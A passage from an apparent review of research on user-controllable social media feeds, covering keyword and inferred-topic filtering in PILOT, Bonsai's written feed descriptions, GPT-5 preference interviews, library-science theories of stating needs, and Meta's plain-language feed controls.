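Goyal and colleagues first studied seven people from university Slack groups. In sessions of about an hour, each person built a feed on a subject they liked, using rules about keywords and authors. The team then expanded PILOT and had ten people compare three versions of it. The simplest relied on quick reactions to posts. The second added preferences that users stated explicitly, and the third also had more tools for inspecting and fixing those preferences.

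Samples of this size are good for finding problems but too small to measure how common they are. If one user in five would run into a particular problem, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of ten participants does. When five out of ten participants agree with a statement, the true share among all users could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, and that range assumes a random sample, which these studies did not have. All but three of the participants across both studies worked or studied in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and two people took part in both.

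The ten-person study also used sources the team had prepared, and everyone tried the simplest version first, so practice may explain some of the differences between versions. Nobody measured precision or recall. One survey statement covered wrongly hidden posts ("The feed filtered out things I actually wanted to see"), but participants understood it in two opposite ways, and Goyal and colleagues left it out of their comparisons.

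### Words and kinds of post

The main problem is that users usually have a kind of post in mind, but a keyword only matches a word. One participant wanted opinion pieces. The obvious keyword is "opinion", but opinion pieces seldom use the word. A filter for "opinion" would miss a column headed "Scrap the fuel tax" and match a news report headed "Public opinion shifts on fuel tax".

The physics papers another participant wanted did not contain the phrase "quantum physics". Physicists writing for each other probably see no need to name their field, and mention entanglement or a type of qubit instead. Somebody who wants to start reading about the subject probably doesn't know it well enough to think of those terms.

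Both of these rules miss posts that the user wants. An exclusion can instead match too many posts and remove ones the user wants. When one participant excluded a dietary term, the feed emptied, and it filled up again only when PILOT matched the term by meaning instead. Similarly, excluding the word "gluten" from a feed of gluten-free recipes would remove nearly all of them, because the word would appear in their descriptions.

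The seven-person study had already produced milder cases. One participant kept seeing political posts, couldn't find satisfactory keywords for them, and instead lowered the accounts that posted them in the feed. Another excluded "hard" to avoid discussions of how difficult a game was, which would also hide a post calling the game hard to put down. A science-fiction fan entered "sci-fi", "scifi" and "science fiction". The expanded PILOT can help with this last, easier problem by suggesting up to eight spellings and close equivalents for a keyword, but a longer list still misses science-fiction posts that use none of those terms.

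### How matching by inferred topic works

PILOT uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to label each post in advance with one to five short topic tags, based on up to 600 characters of its text. The tags can include topics that the post never names. For example, a post about entangled qubits might get the tag "quantum entanglement". When a user enters "quantum physics" as an inferred topic, PILOT first looks for a tag with exactly those words. If there isn't one, it converts the user's term and every tag into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for phrases with similar meanings. It then calculates how similar the term's embedding is to each tag's, where a value of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

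A tag has to pass two tests to count as a match. Its similarity must reach a fixed minimum, and it must also stand out from the other tags in the pool of candidate posts:

z = (similarity of this tag − average similarity of all tags) ÷ standard deviation

For an inclusion or a weight, the similarity must be at least 0.45 and z at least 2.75. For an exclusion, the minimums are 0.50 and 3.25. Suppose "quantum physics" has an average similarity of 0.20 to the tags in a pool, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

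| Tag (invented figures) | Similarity | z | Match for inclusion? | Match for exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entanglement | 0.62 | 4.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Particle physics | 0.50 | 3.0 | Yes | No |
| Astronomy | 0.40 | 2.0 | No | No |

Either test would fail on its own. A broad term such as "life" may be fairly similar to hundreds of tags, so a fixed minimum could let most of them through. If the pool has nothing about physics, some tag will still be the closest to "physics", and it might stand out from the rest even though its similarity is only 0.25.

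Because exclusions use a stricter threshold, the particle-physics post appears both for users who asked for quantum physics and for users who excluded it. Those who asked for it can see at once whether the post belongs, and those who excluded it can exclude particle physics too if they want. With a single threshold for both, the post would disappear from the second group's feeds without their noticing. PILOT also records which rules matched each candidate post and whether the feed showed it, and uses these records to mark hidden posts. X offers nothing comparable for muted words.

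Inferred topics suit the physics papers better than the opinion pieces. PILOT prompts GPT-4o mini for tags describing what a post is about, so "Scrap the fuel tax" would most likely get "fuel tax" and "economy". The designers could also ask for the genre, but they would then have to anticipate the other kinds of post that users might have in mind. PILOT also matches terms shorter than four characters literally, because short acronyms gave unreliable results. An exclusion for "AI" would therefore miss a post that mentions chatbots but doesn't contain the term "AI".

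### Kinds of post that carry a mark

Simple rules can recognise some kinds of post. Paper Skygest is a Bluesky feed of posts about academic papers from accounts that the user follows. It includes posts that link to a journal or preprint site, or that contain at least three keywords typical of paper announcements (Greenwood and Garg, 2026, *Paper Skygest*). About 1,000 people a day used the feed between March and September 2025. A link is a more reliable sign of a post's topic than the participant's keyword was, since people who post about a paper usually link to it whatever words they use.

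The rule finds papers but doesn't select for physics. For papers on the preprint site arXiv, a program can look up the subject category, and quantum physics has its own. A filter on that category would be an excellent rule for the participant who wanted physics, but it would cover only part of the literature. About 14.6% of the posts that Paper Skygest showed linked to arXiv. The feed's popularity also doesn't measure how many posts about papers it misses.

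Writers can also add a hashtag or emoji on purpose so that a feed will pick up their post. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, interviewed 24 people who had built Bluesky feeds for others to use. Of these, 23 relied at least partly on keywords, many of which were hashtags or emoji that writers add for this purpose. If an illustrator adds the right hashtag, the filter can find the drawing without having to classify it. Where that wasn't enough, some creators switched to lists of approved accounts. One large news feed accepts posts only from news organisations that its creator has checked.

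These rules apply to a shared feed, and the people who post have a reason to cooperate with them, whereas a columnist has no reason to add "opinion" to a post for one reader's private filter.

### A reaction without a reason

Users can click "less like this" without choosing any words, but the click doesn't record what was wrong with the post. A user who clicks it on a newspaper's Portuguese opinion column about football may object to the topic, the source, the genre, the language, or any combination of these, and the click is the same in all 15 cases. If the user simply can't read Portuguese but PILOT ranks football posts lower, they will see fewer football posts in English and still get Portuguese posts about cooking.

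In the seven-person study, one participant found a post in a language they couldn't read. They removed the source it probably came from, saw no difference in the feed, and moved on. In the ten-person study, quick reactions sometimes produced preferences broader or narrower than the participant meant.

In *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences*, Feng, Koo and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people to bring the first ten posts from their own feeds, sort them by value, and write at least one reason for each decision. The participants wrote 411 reasons, or about 1.7 per post. Some gave conflicting reasons that a single button can't express. One person had no interest in the Grammy Awards but wanted to keep posts about them to stay up to date. Another found an Instagram picture offensive and wanted no more like it, but still wanted to hear from the person who had posted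 it.

Other reasons came from the participant's situation, so even a perfect description of the post would not have predicted the reaction. One participant wanted short posts when stressed, and another had lately seen too many posts from people further along in their careers.

When a reaction is ambiguous, the natural fix is to ask for the reason, and Goyal and colleagues suggest letting users pick the aspect they meant. Meta already offers some suggested reasons when people dislike a post. A menu of four reasons would clarify why a user disliked the Portuguese football column, but it would require a second decision about a post the user wanted to get rid of quickly.

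### Wishes about the whole feed

Many participants in the ten-person study wanted variety, balance or a certain amount of novelty. They couldn't express this with PILOT's controls, because each control applies to a kind of post, and variety is a property of the whole feed.

Suppose a user wants half football and half music, and there are 30 new posts about each. With a weight of +2 on football and +1 on music, the first ten posts are all about football. Swapping the weights makes them all about music. With equal weights, the mix depends on when people happened to post. No pair of weights reliably gives five of each, because a post's score doesn't depend on what else is in the feed.

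Rules can handle some of these wishes if they apply to the sequence instead of to single posts. LinkedIn's feed used to score each post separately and then enforce spacing, for instance by keeping at least two items between posts by the same author. Borisyuk, Hertel and colleagues (2025), in *From Features to Transformers*, considered such rules limiting because they treat every user alike, and replaced them with a model that scores the top ten posts together. PILOT similarly takes no more than 600 of its 2,000 candidate posts from any one source, so a busy source can't crowd out the others. But the designers chose that limit, and users cannot set a similar one for topics.

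A rule such as "at most one post in three about football" is easy to write, and a better tool could support it. "Balanced" is harder, since somebody has to decide whether to balance topics, authors or political views. Designers can make that decision themselves and give users a switch. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) tested one in a recommendation system and found that users preferred personalised results by default but valued the option of more diverse ones. Like Meta's political setting, such a switch is useful to people whose idea of diversity is close to the designers'.

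### Preference debt

Rules that make sense individually can work badly together. Suppose a user who cares about climate but is tired of politics gives "climate" a weight of +3 and "politics" a weight of −3. A post about a new climate law that contains both words scores 3 − 3 = 0, so it ranks no higher than a post that matches neither rule, even though it may be just what the user wanted to see. Twenty rules form 190 pairs that could conflict this way (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and forty rules form 780.

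Goyal and colleagues call the resulting maintenance work "preference debt". It builds up when stored reactions and rules no longer represent what the user wants, and the user has to find out which ones are causing the problem. Some entries are out of date, and others never match anything. One participant expected quick reactions to "mess up" the feed, so that it would need occasional repairs. Another tidied the stored preferences before adding any new ones. The sessions were too short to show how much debt people would build up over months. Zhou and colleagues spoke to people who had kept using their rules over time, including some who had got a text-matching pattern to work without being sure how. They tried to change their settings as little as possible.

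Software could help with the cleaning. PILOT's history lets users return to an earlier state, and one participant used it. Goyal and colleagues also suggest giving temporary preferences an expiry date, as some platforms do with muted words, and flagging entries that contradict each other. They point to SemanticCommit, a tool that checks written lists of what a user wants from an AI system for conflicts. Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Commit*, tried it with 12 people who were adding instructions to existing lists. Half had the tool flag possible conflicts before they let it change anything, then dealt with the conflicts one by one, although it could have revised the whole list at once. They seem to have wanted to see what a change would affect before making it.

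This kind of conflict finder would probably miss the climate example, because "more climate" and "less politics" conflict only when a post is about both. A tool has to test the rules on real posts to find such a conflict. PILOT's records make this possible because they list the weights that went into each post's score.

### Where the controls worked

Participants in the ten-person study used broad controls to set the general direction of the feed, made small corrections on individual posts, and kept filters for things they wanted gone completely, where a strict rule is an advantage. One person in the seven-person study found filters the most helpful control because their effect was "binary", while another avoided them for the same reason, worried about missing something good. A filter suits a user who would rather lose some good posts than see a bad one, but a weight is safer when the user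 isn't sure how well the keyword fits. Excluding an author also let people stop seeing somebody's posts without blocking them, since one participant thought blocking might look mean.

The richer versions didn't necessarily feel like more work, even though participants had more to learn. Participants cared more about whether they could check what a control had done and correct it. A single button is quick to press, but if it has the wrong effect, the user may have to press it many more times, with no way of telling whether it is helping. Writing "less football" takes longer, but the user can find that entry later and delete it.

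The expanded PILOT also made rules easier to write. A user can describe a feed in a sentence, and GPT-4o mini turns it into up to eight proposed filters and weights, which take effect only if the user accepts them. For example, "no football" becomes an exclusion and "less football" becomes a negative weight. The language model never ranks the posts. PILOT always produces the same feed from the same posts, rules and settings at the same moment, so a user who changes one rule can see what that rule does. Bonsai, another feed builder for Bluesky, relies much more on written descriptions.

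Of the ten participants, one said the simplest version got in the way of reading, three said this about the next version and five about the fullest. These numbers are too small to settle much. Even if only four people changed their answers between the simplest and the fullest version, all in the same direction, chance would produce a result that one-sided one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴). The complaint is still plausible, since people often open a feed to relax. One participant said that so much control made it easy to get "hyperspecific", which might be counterproductive. Five suggested a separate mode for adjusting the feed, so that they could just read the rest of the time.

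## Describing a whole feed in words: Bonsai and feed interviews

Unlike PILOT, Bonsai uses a language model to evaluate every candidate post against the user's written instructions. Users can ask for opinion pieces, or for posts by people who make video games, without working out which keywords those posts contain.

### What Bonsai's users could and couldn't describe

In Bonsai, the user describes the feed they want in a text box. OpenAI's GPT-4o turns the description into suggested sources, such as accounts, searches and existing feeds, and into short prompts about what to include or limit. The user can edit all of these and marks each prompt as "strongly prefer", "prefer", "show less often" or "never show". GPT-4o then scores each post from 0 to 10. Posts that fit a "strongly prefer" prompt get 8 or more, posts that fit no prompt get 3 or 4, and posts that fit a "never show" prompt get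 0 and are removed. Bonsai ranks the rest by combining this score with how recent and popular each post is.

*BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 15 Bluesky users, 14 of them academics, before and after they tried the tool for a median of 11 days.

Some participants found describing a feed in words far better than the tools they had used before. One had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky to get rid of politics but still saw political posts. With Bonsai, this person could see researchers' posts about their work without seeing their posts about politics, which blocking accounts can't do. Another, who had built feeds with a rule-based tool, liked saying what they wanted in a "stream of consciousness" instead of combining keywords. A third called description "more elegant" than muting and blocking, but added that those cruder methods might work perfectly for some purposes.

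Other participants couldn't put their preferences into words. One struggled to describe a kind of post they kept seeing and disliked, in which somebody mentioned that a tool existed without exactly advertising it. Another tried to describe their own sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do". A third quoted the American judge who wrote of pornography "I know it when I see it", as some journalists do when asked to define news. Some participants wanted to point to posts they liked or disliked instead of describing them.

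A few users could have written the instruction but didn't like doing it. One wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when the people living through the conflict couldn't tune it out. Muting a word might feel less like stating a principle, although the woman who hated typing a slur into a word filter had a similar problem.

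Seven annotators compared posts from 14 of the feeds with the users' prompts. They rated 70% of the posts as relevant or better, 16% as not relevant, and 7% as posts that Bonsai should have excluded. So nearly a quarter of the posts didn't fit even the written prompts. These ratings don't measure how well the prompts captured what users wanted, because the annotators judged the posts only against the prompts.

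Six of the 15 participants were disappointed with their first feed, but unclear wording wasn't always the cause. One participant's request for people in their local area was clear, but Bonsai had no data on where anyone lived.

### An interview before the feed

Popowski and colleagues use the term "articulation gap" for the difference between what people want from a feed and what they manage to state, and they tested whether an interview could narrow it. The 400 participants, all regular Twitter users in the United States, each chose a kind of feed and described it. The team then randomly assigned them either to an interview with OpenAI's GPT-5 or to writing a second description with written guidance. The guidance covered what the feed was for, which topics they wanted, how they wanted to feel, and what to prioritise or avoid. GPT-5 had to cover much the same subjects in its interviews.

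The interview had three main stages. GPT-5 first asked about purpose, for example whether posts should give practical advice, break news or offer analysis. It then asked about topics, including neighbouring ones the participant might or might not want. Finally, it asked about qualities such as tone, and about anything that would spoil the feed. GPT-5 asked one question at a time, usually with examples, and aimed for two or three questions per stage. After each answer, the participant marked that preference as mild, ordinary or essential. GPT-5 then wrote a specification like the one for "unbiased news", which the participant could correct.

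Building the feed took two steps. GPT-5 first wrote a short, broad paragraph about topics that might be relevant, and discarded posts that had nothing to do with them. It then rated each remaining post from 0 to 1 against the full specification. Popowski and colleagues had earlier tried combining the steps, but posts on unwanted topics got high ratings because they had other qualities the user liked. Suppose somebody wants short, factual posts about baseball and none about cricket. A cricket score is short and factual, so it could get a high rating if the steps were combined. Checking relevance first gives the system a chance to remove the post before rating it.

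The posts came from a fixed collection of 20,000. Participants saw their two feeds side by side in random order, rated the top 20 posts in each, and said which feed they preferred. The table also includes an earlier study of 102 people, which used a previous version of the interview.

| | Preferred second feed | No preference | Preferred first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, 400-person study | 48% | 23% | 29% |
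| Written guidance, 400-person study | 33% | 37% | 28% |
| Interview, earlier study | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| Written guidance, earlier study | 31% | 44% | 25% |

In the larger study, the preference for the interview feed was statistically significant, but the preference for the feed written with guidance was not. The interview also raised the share of posts that participants liked from 50% to 56% and lowered the share they disliked from 28% to 22%, or about one more liked post and one fewer disliked post in a feed of 20. Written guidance didn't reliably change the ratings either. Many people barely changed their descriptions, and some couldn't tell their two feeds apart.

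The earlier result was close to a tie, although participants liked the individual posts from the interview feeds better in that study too. Popowski and colleagues then added the importance ratings and told GPT-5 to suggest only kinds of post that appear on Bluesky. These changes may have helped, but if about half of the 102 people had the interview, a true figure of 48% could easily have come out as 40% by chance.

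It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the questions. The interview feeds used a long specification with scoring bands, written by GPT-5, while the other feeds used whatever the participant had typed. A third group, whose first descriptions GPT-5 expanded without asking questions, would have helped separate the effect of the questions from that of the longer specification. When Gemini expanded descriptions of images in *Agile Deliberation*, it did better with users' answers than without them, so the answers probably mattered here too.

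### Soccer, Ohio and the Buffalo Bills

One participant asked for live scores, injury reports, trade rumours and analysis, along with facts about "different sports". The feed built from this description matched its wording but was mostly about soccer, which the participant didn't want at all. In answer to a GPT-5 interview question about which sports or leagues to follow, the participant named American football, basketball, baseball and UFC, a mixed martial arts competition. The new specification excluded nearly everything else, and the participant liked the result much more.

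This person surely knew before the interview that they followed the NFL and not soccer, but they hadn't mentioned it, perhaps because "sports" means leagues like the NFL in most of their conversations. A careful reader might have guessed it from "trade rumours", since American teams trade players, whereas soccer clubs usually buy and sell them.

Another participant wanted to learn about current events and what was happening in "my community", but the description didn't include its location. GPT-5 asked, and the participant said northeast Ohio. The resulting feed prioritized local weather, business, road works and events. The participant complained that the first feed had more irrelevant weather alerts, presumably for other places. The interview supplied a fact about the user, which a platform that already knew the user's location could have filled in without asking.

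A third participant described their topics about as exactly as anyone can, naming two teams, the Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners. GPT-5 asked whether updates should be strictly factual or could include some excitement, and the participant chose factual and marked it essential. They later complained that the first feed contained a lot of opinions. It is harder to tell whether this participant had always disliked fans' opinions or had never thought about tone until GPT-5 offered them a choice.

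### Why people leave things out

Popowski and colleagues connect these omissions to several older ideas from psychology and library science. None of them accounts for all three cases.

One is the illusion of explanatory depth, which means that people think they can explain something in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil measured it. Participants rated how well they understood objects such as zips and can openers, and their ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of a few. Someone might similarly feel they know exactly what they find funny until they have to write it down.

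That may well describe the Bonsai user who struggled with humour, but it doesn't describe the sports fan, who could name four leagues as soon as GPT-5 asked. The original illusion was also strongest for mechanisms. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people overrate their ability to explain how a toilet works more than their ability to recall a film. Listing what one likes seems closer to recalling a film. Researchers could test the idea on feeds by asking people how well they know what they want before and after they describe it, but Popowski and colleagues didn't do this.

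The planning fallacy fits a different kind of omission. People who make plans tend to overlook what could go wrong. Participants described the posts they hoped for and forgot the ones that would spoil the feed, such as self-promotion, bare advertising links or news of a sick dog. The written guidance reminded people to think about posts to avoid, but it failed, which suggests that forgetting isn't the whole problem and that people need to see a specific example. Few people will think of sick dogs when asked what they want to avoid in a feed about pets, but most can say whether they would mind seeing them.

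Librarians have dealt with vague requests for much longer than feed designers have. In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), Taylor distinguished four levels of information need. The need begins as a vague dissatisfaction that the person may not be able to express. It then becomes a rambling description in their head, and after that a clear question. Finally, the person rewords the question to suit what they think the library can supply, which Taylor called the "compromised need". One reader's question about whether a certain place existed turned into a search for information on rat repellents.

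Feed descriptions can be compromised in the same way. Popowski and colleagues think people write mainly about topics because existing platforms let them search and filter by topic. Bonsai's users also adjusted their wording to suit the system. One expected the description to go into a prompt and worried about how to phrase it. Another, who worked with language models, hesitated because they were unsure what a model could do with it.

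The evidence for Taylor's account is thin. Taylor interviewed librarians at specialist libraries and had about twenty students keep records of their own searches. But Pikas (2007), in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, points out that the four levels didn't come from this research. They had appeared in Taylor's earlier work, partly credited to somebody else. Taylor also gave no details of how the interviews were analysed. The levels are a useful way to describe how a request changes, but the study didn't test whether people go through them.

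Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) argued in *ASK for Information Retrieval* that people search because something is missing from their knowledge, and that the same gap prevents them from saying what would fill it. They called this an "anomalous state of knowledge". Most search systems return the documents that best match a request, which works only if the person can specify what they need. When they analysed how 35 people described their problems, they judged that only two had the kind of need that best-match searching suited. They presented their starting point as a restatement and perhaps an extension of Taylor's account, so their work doesn't independently confirm it.

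Their theory fits the PILOT participant who wanted papers on quantum physics, if that person was new to the field. It fits the sports fan poorly, because the fan didn't lack knowledge about sport. The theory also assumes that people are trying to solve a problem, and people often read a feed without one. An engineer can tell whether a paper answered the question, but someone who opens Bluesky to relax may have no standard that clear for judging the feed.

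The most practical of these ideas is the reference interview, in which a librarian questions a reader before searching. Taylor found that people who can't define what they want can often explain why they need it, which supports Popowski and colleagues' choice to have GPT-5 ask about purpose first. One of Taylor's librarians said that having readers write the question down "doesn't help one bit", because writing gives no feedback. Similarly, in the 400-person study, the interview helped but the written guidance didn't.

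Good librarians also knew what was in the collection, and sometimes they paused to do a quick search and ask the reader, "Is this what you mean?" GPT-5 had a rough knowledge of what people post on social media, but it couldn't look through the available posts during the interview or show the participant any of them. This led to some of the worst interview feeds.

### Finding a preference or forming one

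Asking the sports fan about leagues brought out a preference he or she already had. But Popowski and colleagues also say that interviews can help people form preferences. Participants often repeated GPT-5's suggestions in their answers, and some copied and pasted them. A person who adopts a suggestion may have recognised what they wanted all along, or may have only just decided, as Hart's lawmakers had to when the toy car arrived at the park.

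The ratings offer some indirect evidence. Everybody wrote their first description before the random assignment, so the first feeds in the two groups should have been about equally good. Yet participants who had only read the guidance were more likely to rate a post from their first feed highly, with odds 1.36 times those of the interviewed group. Within the interviewed group, the odds of a higher rating were 1.28 times as high for posts from the interview feed as for posts from the first feed. So interviewed participants rated posts from their interview feed about as highly as the others rated posts from their first feed.

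Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more exacting by making them think harder about what they wanted. Disappointment may also explain the harsher ratings. While they waited for their feeds, interviewed participants rated their success at the task at 17.1 out of 20 on average, compared with 15.1 for the guidance group, and people who think they have explained what they want successfully will probably expect to get it. This is more plausible than the explanation that the first feed looked worse next to a better one, which wouldn't account for interviewed people rating their second feed harshly too. The harsher ratings show that the interview changed how people judged posts, but not whether their underlying preferences had changed.

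In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) looked more directly at what people need before they can state a preference. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater, then asked each of them ten questions about features such as price, neckline and material. Participants could answer at once, ask for examples, or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

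The same division makes sense for feeds. A question was enough to learn which leagues the sports fan followed. Someone describing their sense of humour probably needs to see some jokes, and a user may need an explanation of what a preprint is before deciding whether to allow posts about preprints. Saracay and colleagues also found that people differed in which features they needed help with, so a standard questionnaire would include questions that some users can't answer yet.

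Stating a preference after seeing examples doesn't prove that the person had it before or would keep it. Saracay and colleagues counted any written preference as a success. They also tested five AI shopping assistants on simulated customers. Each customer had a fixed target item but knew only some of the features that mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when it had the full list of preferences. After a five-turn conversation, the customer ended up with the right item only 28% of the time. This shows how much accuracy an assistant can lose by failing to draw out what a customer wants. But customers with fixed targets can only discover their preferences, so the test leaves out people who are still forming theirs.

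Interviewing the same person twice with different suggestions could help tell the two apart. The sports fan would presumably name the same leagues both times. If the Bills fan asked for factual updates after one set of examples and for jokes and excitement after another, that would suggest the interview had helped form the preference. None of these studies tried this. Popowski and colleagues' participants all gave their ratings in a single session, so the preferences they had just stated may not have lasted.

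A newly formed preference can still be useful if the person sticks to it when they see real posts, so it makes sense to show some before finishing the specification. *When and How to Ask* (2026) found that people talking to a recommendation system favoured questions about general features early in a conversation and about specific items later, as their preferences became more concrete. A feed interview could do the same by asking about purpose and topics first, then showing a few borderline posts, as *Agile Deliberation* did with pictures of salads.

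### When more detail makes a feed worse

In the earlier study, one participant asked for positive posts that would help them enjoy life, grow and learn. By the end of the interview, the specification had become about 170 words about the inner workings of high-fashion workshops. The participant approved it but, after seeing both feeds, preferred the first because it was more positive.

The added details diluted the wish that mattered most. Suppose a user first asks for two things, that a post be positive and that it teach the reader something, and the interview then adds six details about fashion. If all eight count equally, two invented posts would score as follows.

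| Post | Score on the first description | Score after the interview |
|---|---|---|
| A cheerful explanation of how a town restored its river | 2 out of 2 | 2 out of 8 |
| A bleak but informative account of work in a fashion house | 1 out of 2 | 7 out of 8 |

A long passage about fashion could easily have a similar effect with GPT-5, even though GPT-5 doesn't add up points like this. A short description sets priorities because people tend to write down what matters most to them, and little else competes with it.

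Popowski and colleagues added the importance ratings to deal with this problem. If the participant had marked positivity as essential, the newer scoring format would put the bleak post at 0.5 or below and the cheerful one between 0.5 and 0.7. This works only if the finished specification makes clear which requirements are essential, and the one for "unbiased news" didn't. Participants also can't use three levels of importance to express a preference that depends on the situation, such as wanting long posts about science but short ones about sport.

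Extra conditions can also leave too few posts to choose from. If 2% of the 20,000 posts are about the right subject, the feed has 400 to draw on. Suppose the interview adds four conditions about tone, length and so on, and that a third of the posts meet each one, independently of the others. The number that meet all four is

400 × (1/3)⁴ ≈ 5

The other 15 places in a 20-post feed must go to posts that fail at least one condition. Some of these may barely be about the subject, because the relevance step lets in neighbouring topics. A participant who wanted Star Wars posts complained that some posts in the interview feed didn't seem related at all, and that the first feed had more about Star Wars. A few people got no posts at all. In the earlier study, eight participants complained of irrelevant posts in their interview feed. For four of them, the posts in that feed had scored markedly lower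 than those in the first feed, evidently because the system had run out of good matches.

A larger collection would help, and so would a warning during the interview that hardly any posts meet all the conditions. But the feed could still become repetitive, which was another common complaint. The more exactly a specification describes the ideal post, the more alike the highest-scoring posts will be. GPT-5 rated each post separately, so a fifth post about the same baseball trade could score as highly as the first. PILOT's weights had the same limitation.

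How much detail helps seems to depend on what the person left out of their first description. In the earlier study, people who started with specific topics tended to prefer their first feed, although the pattern was weak. One had listed several sciences and named many comedians. Someone who had asked only for posts about music, art, food and nature had more to gain from further questions. Many of those who preferred the interview feed had also been good at telling GPT-5 when they didn't care about something. Others answered questions they had no strong feelings about, and GPT-5 added those answers to the specification with the rest.

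## Plain-language feed controls on Threads, Instagram and Facebook

The interview tool ranked posts by how well they fitted the user's specification. Some large platforms now also accept requests in ordinary words, but they add each request to a feed that already ranks posts by what the user is likely to click on. A request can therefore change the feed very little even when the platform interprets it correctly.

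### What users can ask for

Threads users addressed posts to the algorithm long before doing so had any effect. Entrepreneur's *Threads Turns 'Dear Algo' Meme Into Official Feature* describes how complaints about the feed became a meme. One post, addressed to "Dear algorithm", asked for other people who missed Gil Amelio, who ran Apple in the 1990s.

In February 2026, Meta began adjusting Threads feeds in response to "Dear Algo" posts. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), a user types "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of, and their feed changes for three days. Anyone who reposts the request applies it to their own feed.

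Threads has to approve each request before it affects the feed. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that the feed should change soon after approval, ideally within minutes, and that posts shown because of a request would include a note explaining why they appeared.

Public requests are awkward when the subject is personal, such as wanting fewer posts about babies after a miscarriage. In June, Meta added a private version called "Your Algo", which also lets users choose how long a request lasts (Meta, *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads*, 2026).

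Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lets users edit a list of topics that the app has inferred from their activity. According to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, Instagram first tested the feature on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025. So far it handles only topics, but Ziyauddin (2026) reported that Instagram plans to add people, moods and formats.

Facebook's version also has a list of topics, and since 13 October 2026 users have been able to write to a chatbot instead (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Anna, who wanted fewer posts about politicians but not fewer about vaccines, can now write that, which the political-content setting never allowed. When users tap "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask a follow-up question so that they can explain their reaction. Meta told users that their recommendations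 would adapt "within the same session" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*).

| Control | How the user asks | Where it applies | A limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads, "Dear Algo" | In a public post | Threads feed | Lasts three days |
| Threads, "Your Algo" | In a private request | Threads feed | Lasts one, three or seven days |
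| Instagram, "Your Algorithm" | By editing a list of topics | Main feed, Explore and Reels | Can't ask for more posts from followed accounts |
| Facebook, "Your Algorithm" | By editing a list or writing to a chatbot | Main feed and Reels | Extra weight for a new interest is temporary |

The short time limits on Threads suit temporary wishes, such as Meta's examples of a live basketball game and a television programme that the user hasn't caught up on. The limits work badly for lasting wishes, because someone who never wants to see diet posts would have to renew a seven-day request 52 times a year. Hayes said that the three-day limit might change, and that engaging with many of the requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them. A request to see more of a topic can therefore have an effect beyond three days. This helps much less with requests to see less of a topic, because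 users can't engage with posts that don't appear.

Facebook gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). After that, the interest's weight presumably depends on what the user clicks on and watches.

Instagram's exclusion of followed accounts is odd, because "show me more from the people I follow" is one of the clearest requests a user could make. Bell (2026) put the omission in the headline of *You Can Personalize Your Instagram Algorithm Now*. The reason may be partly technical. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* says the system that chooses suggested posts doesn't choose posts from followed accounts. An essay in the Civic Tech Field Guide's entry on "Your Algorithm" acknowledges that following accounts used to be a meaningful way for people to shape what they saw.

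The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) noted that users still want a chronological feed of people they follow. Meta offers one as a separate view, along with a feed of favourite accounts. "Accounts I follow, newest first" is a complete rule that a program can apply without error and without a language model.

### From a request to a ranking

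*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta built and tested to handle such requests. The paper doesn't name the app where the system ran, and the system may differ from those behind the controls above. One of the paper's examples of a request that ordinary buttons can't express is "Show me more tech news but avoid AI hype".

The system first uses a language model to interpret the request and combine it with a written profile of the user's likes and dislikes. The model merges duplicates, gives more weight to recurring subjects, removes contradictions and adds related interests. These edits could prevent some of the preference debt that builds up in PILOT, but each one could also change what the user said. For example, if the user had earlier asked for more about AI research, the model would have to determine whether "avoid AI hype" contradicts that request.

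When a user adds a positive interest, the system also searches for posts about it. Most feed rules can act only on posts that the platform has already gathered, and the search avoids this limit. But a search for technology may find thousands of posts, and the system keeps those with the highest predicted engagement. So the platform's prediction of what the user will click on already affects which tech news is available.

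Next, the system describes each candidate post in words, using information such as its topics and creator, and gives the descriptions and the profile to a second language model. This model scores all the candidates at once, giving positive scores to posts that match something the user likes and negative scores to those that match something the user wants to avoid. If the descriptions record topics but not tone, the model will have trouble telling AI hype from other posts about AI.

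The system then removes any post whose score is below a fixed threshold, however likely the user was to click on it. It ranks the rest by a blend of two numbers:

Final score = α × match with the profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the request counts. At 0, the request does not affect the order of the remaining posts, and at 1, predicted engagement does not affect it. Finally, the system adds a short explanation to some of the top posts, such as "Because you asked for more" of a topic.

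### What the blend does to an instruction

Suppose a report on a new battery scores 0.9 for how well it matches the request for tech news, but only 0.2 for predicted engagement because this user seldom clicks on such reports. A celebrity video scores 0 for matching the request and 0.6 for predicted engagement.

| α | Battery report | Celebrity video | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | Celebrity video |
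| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.42 | Celebrity video |
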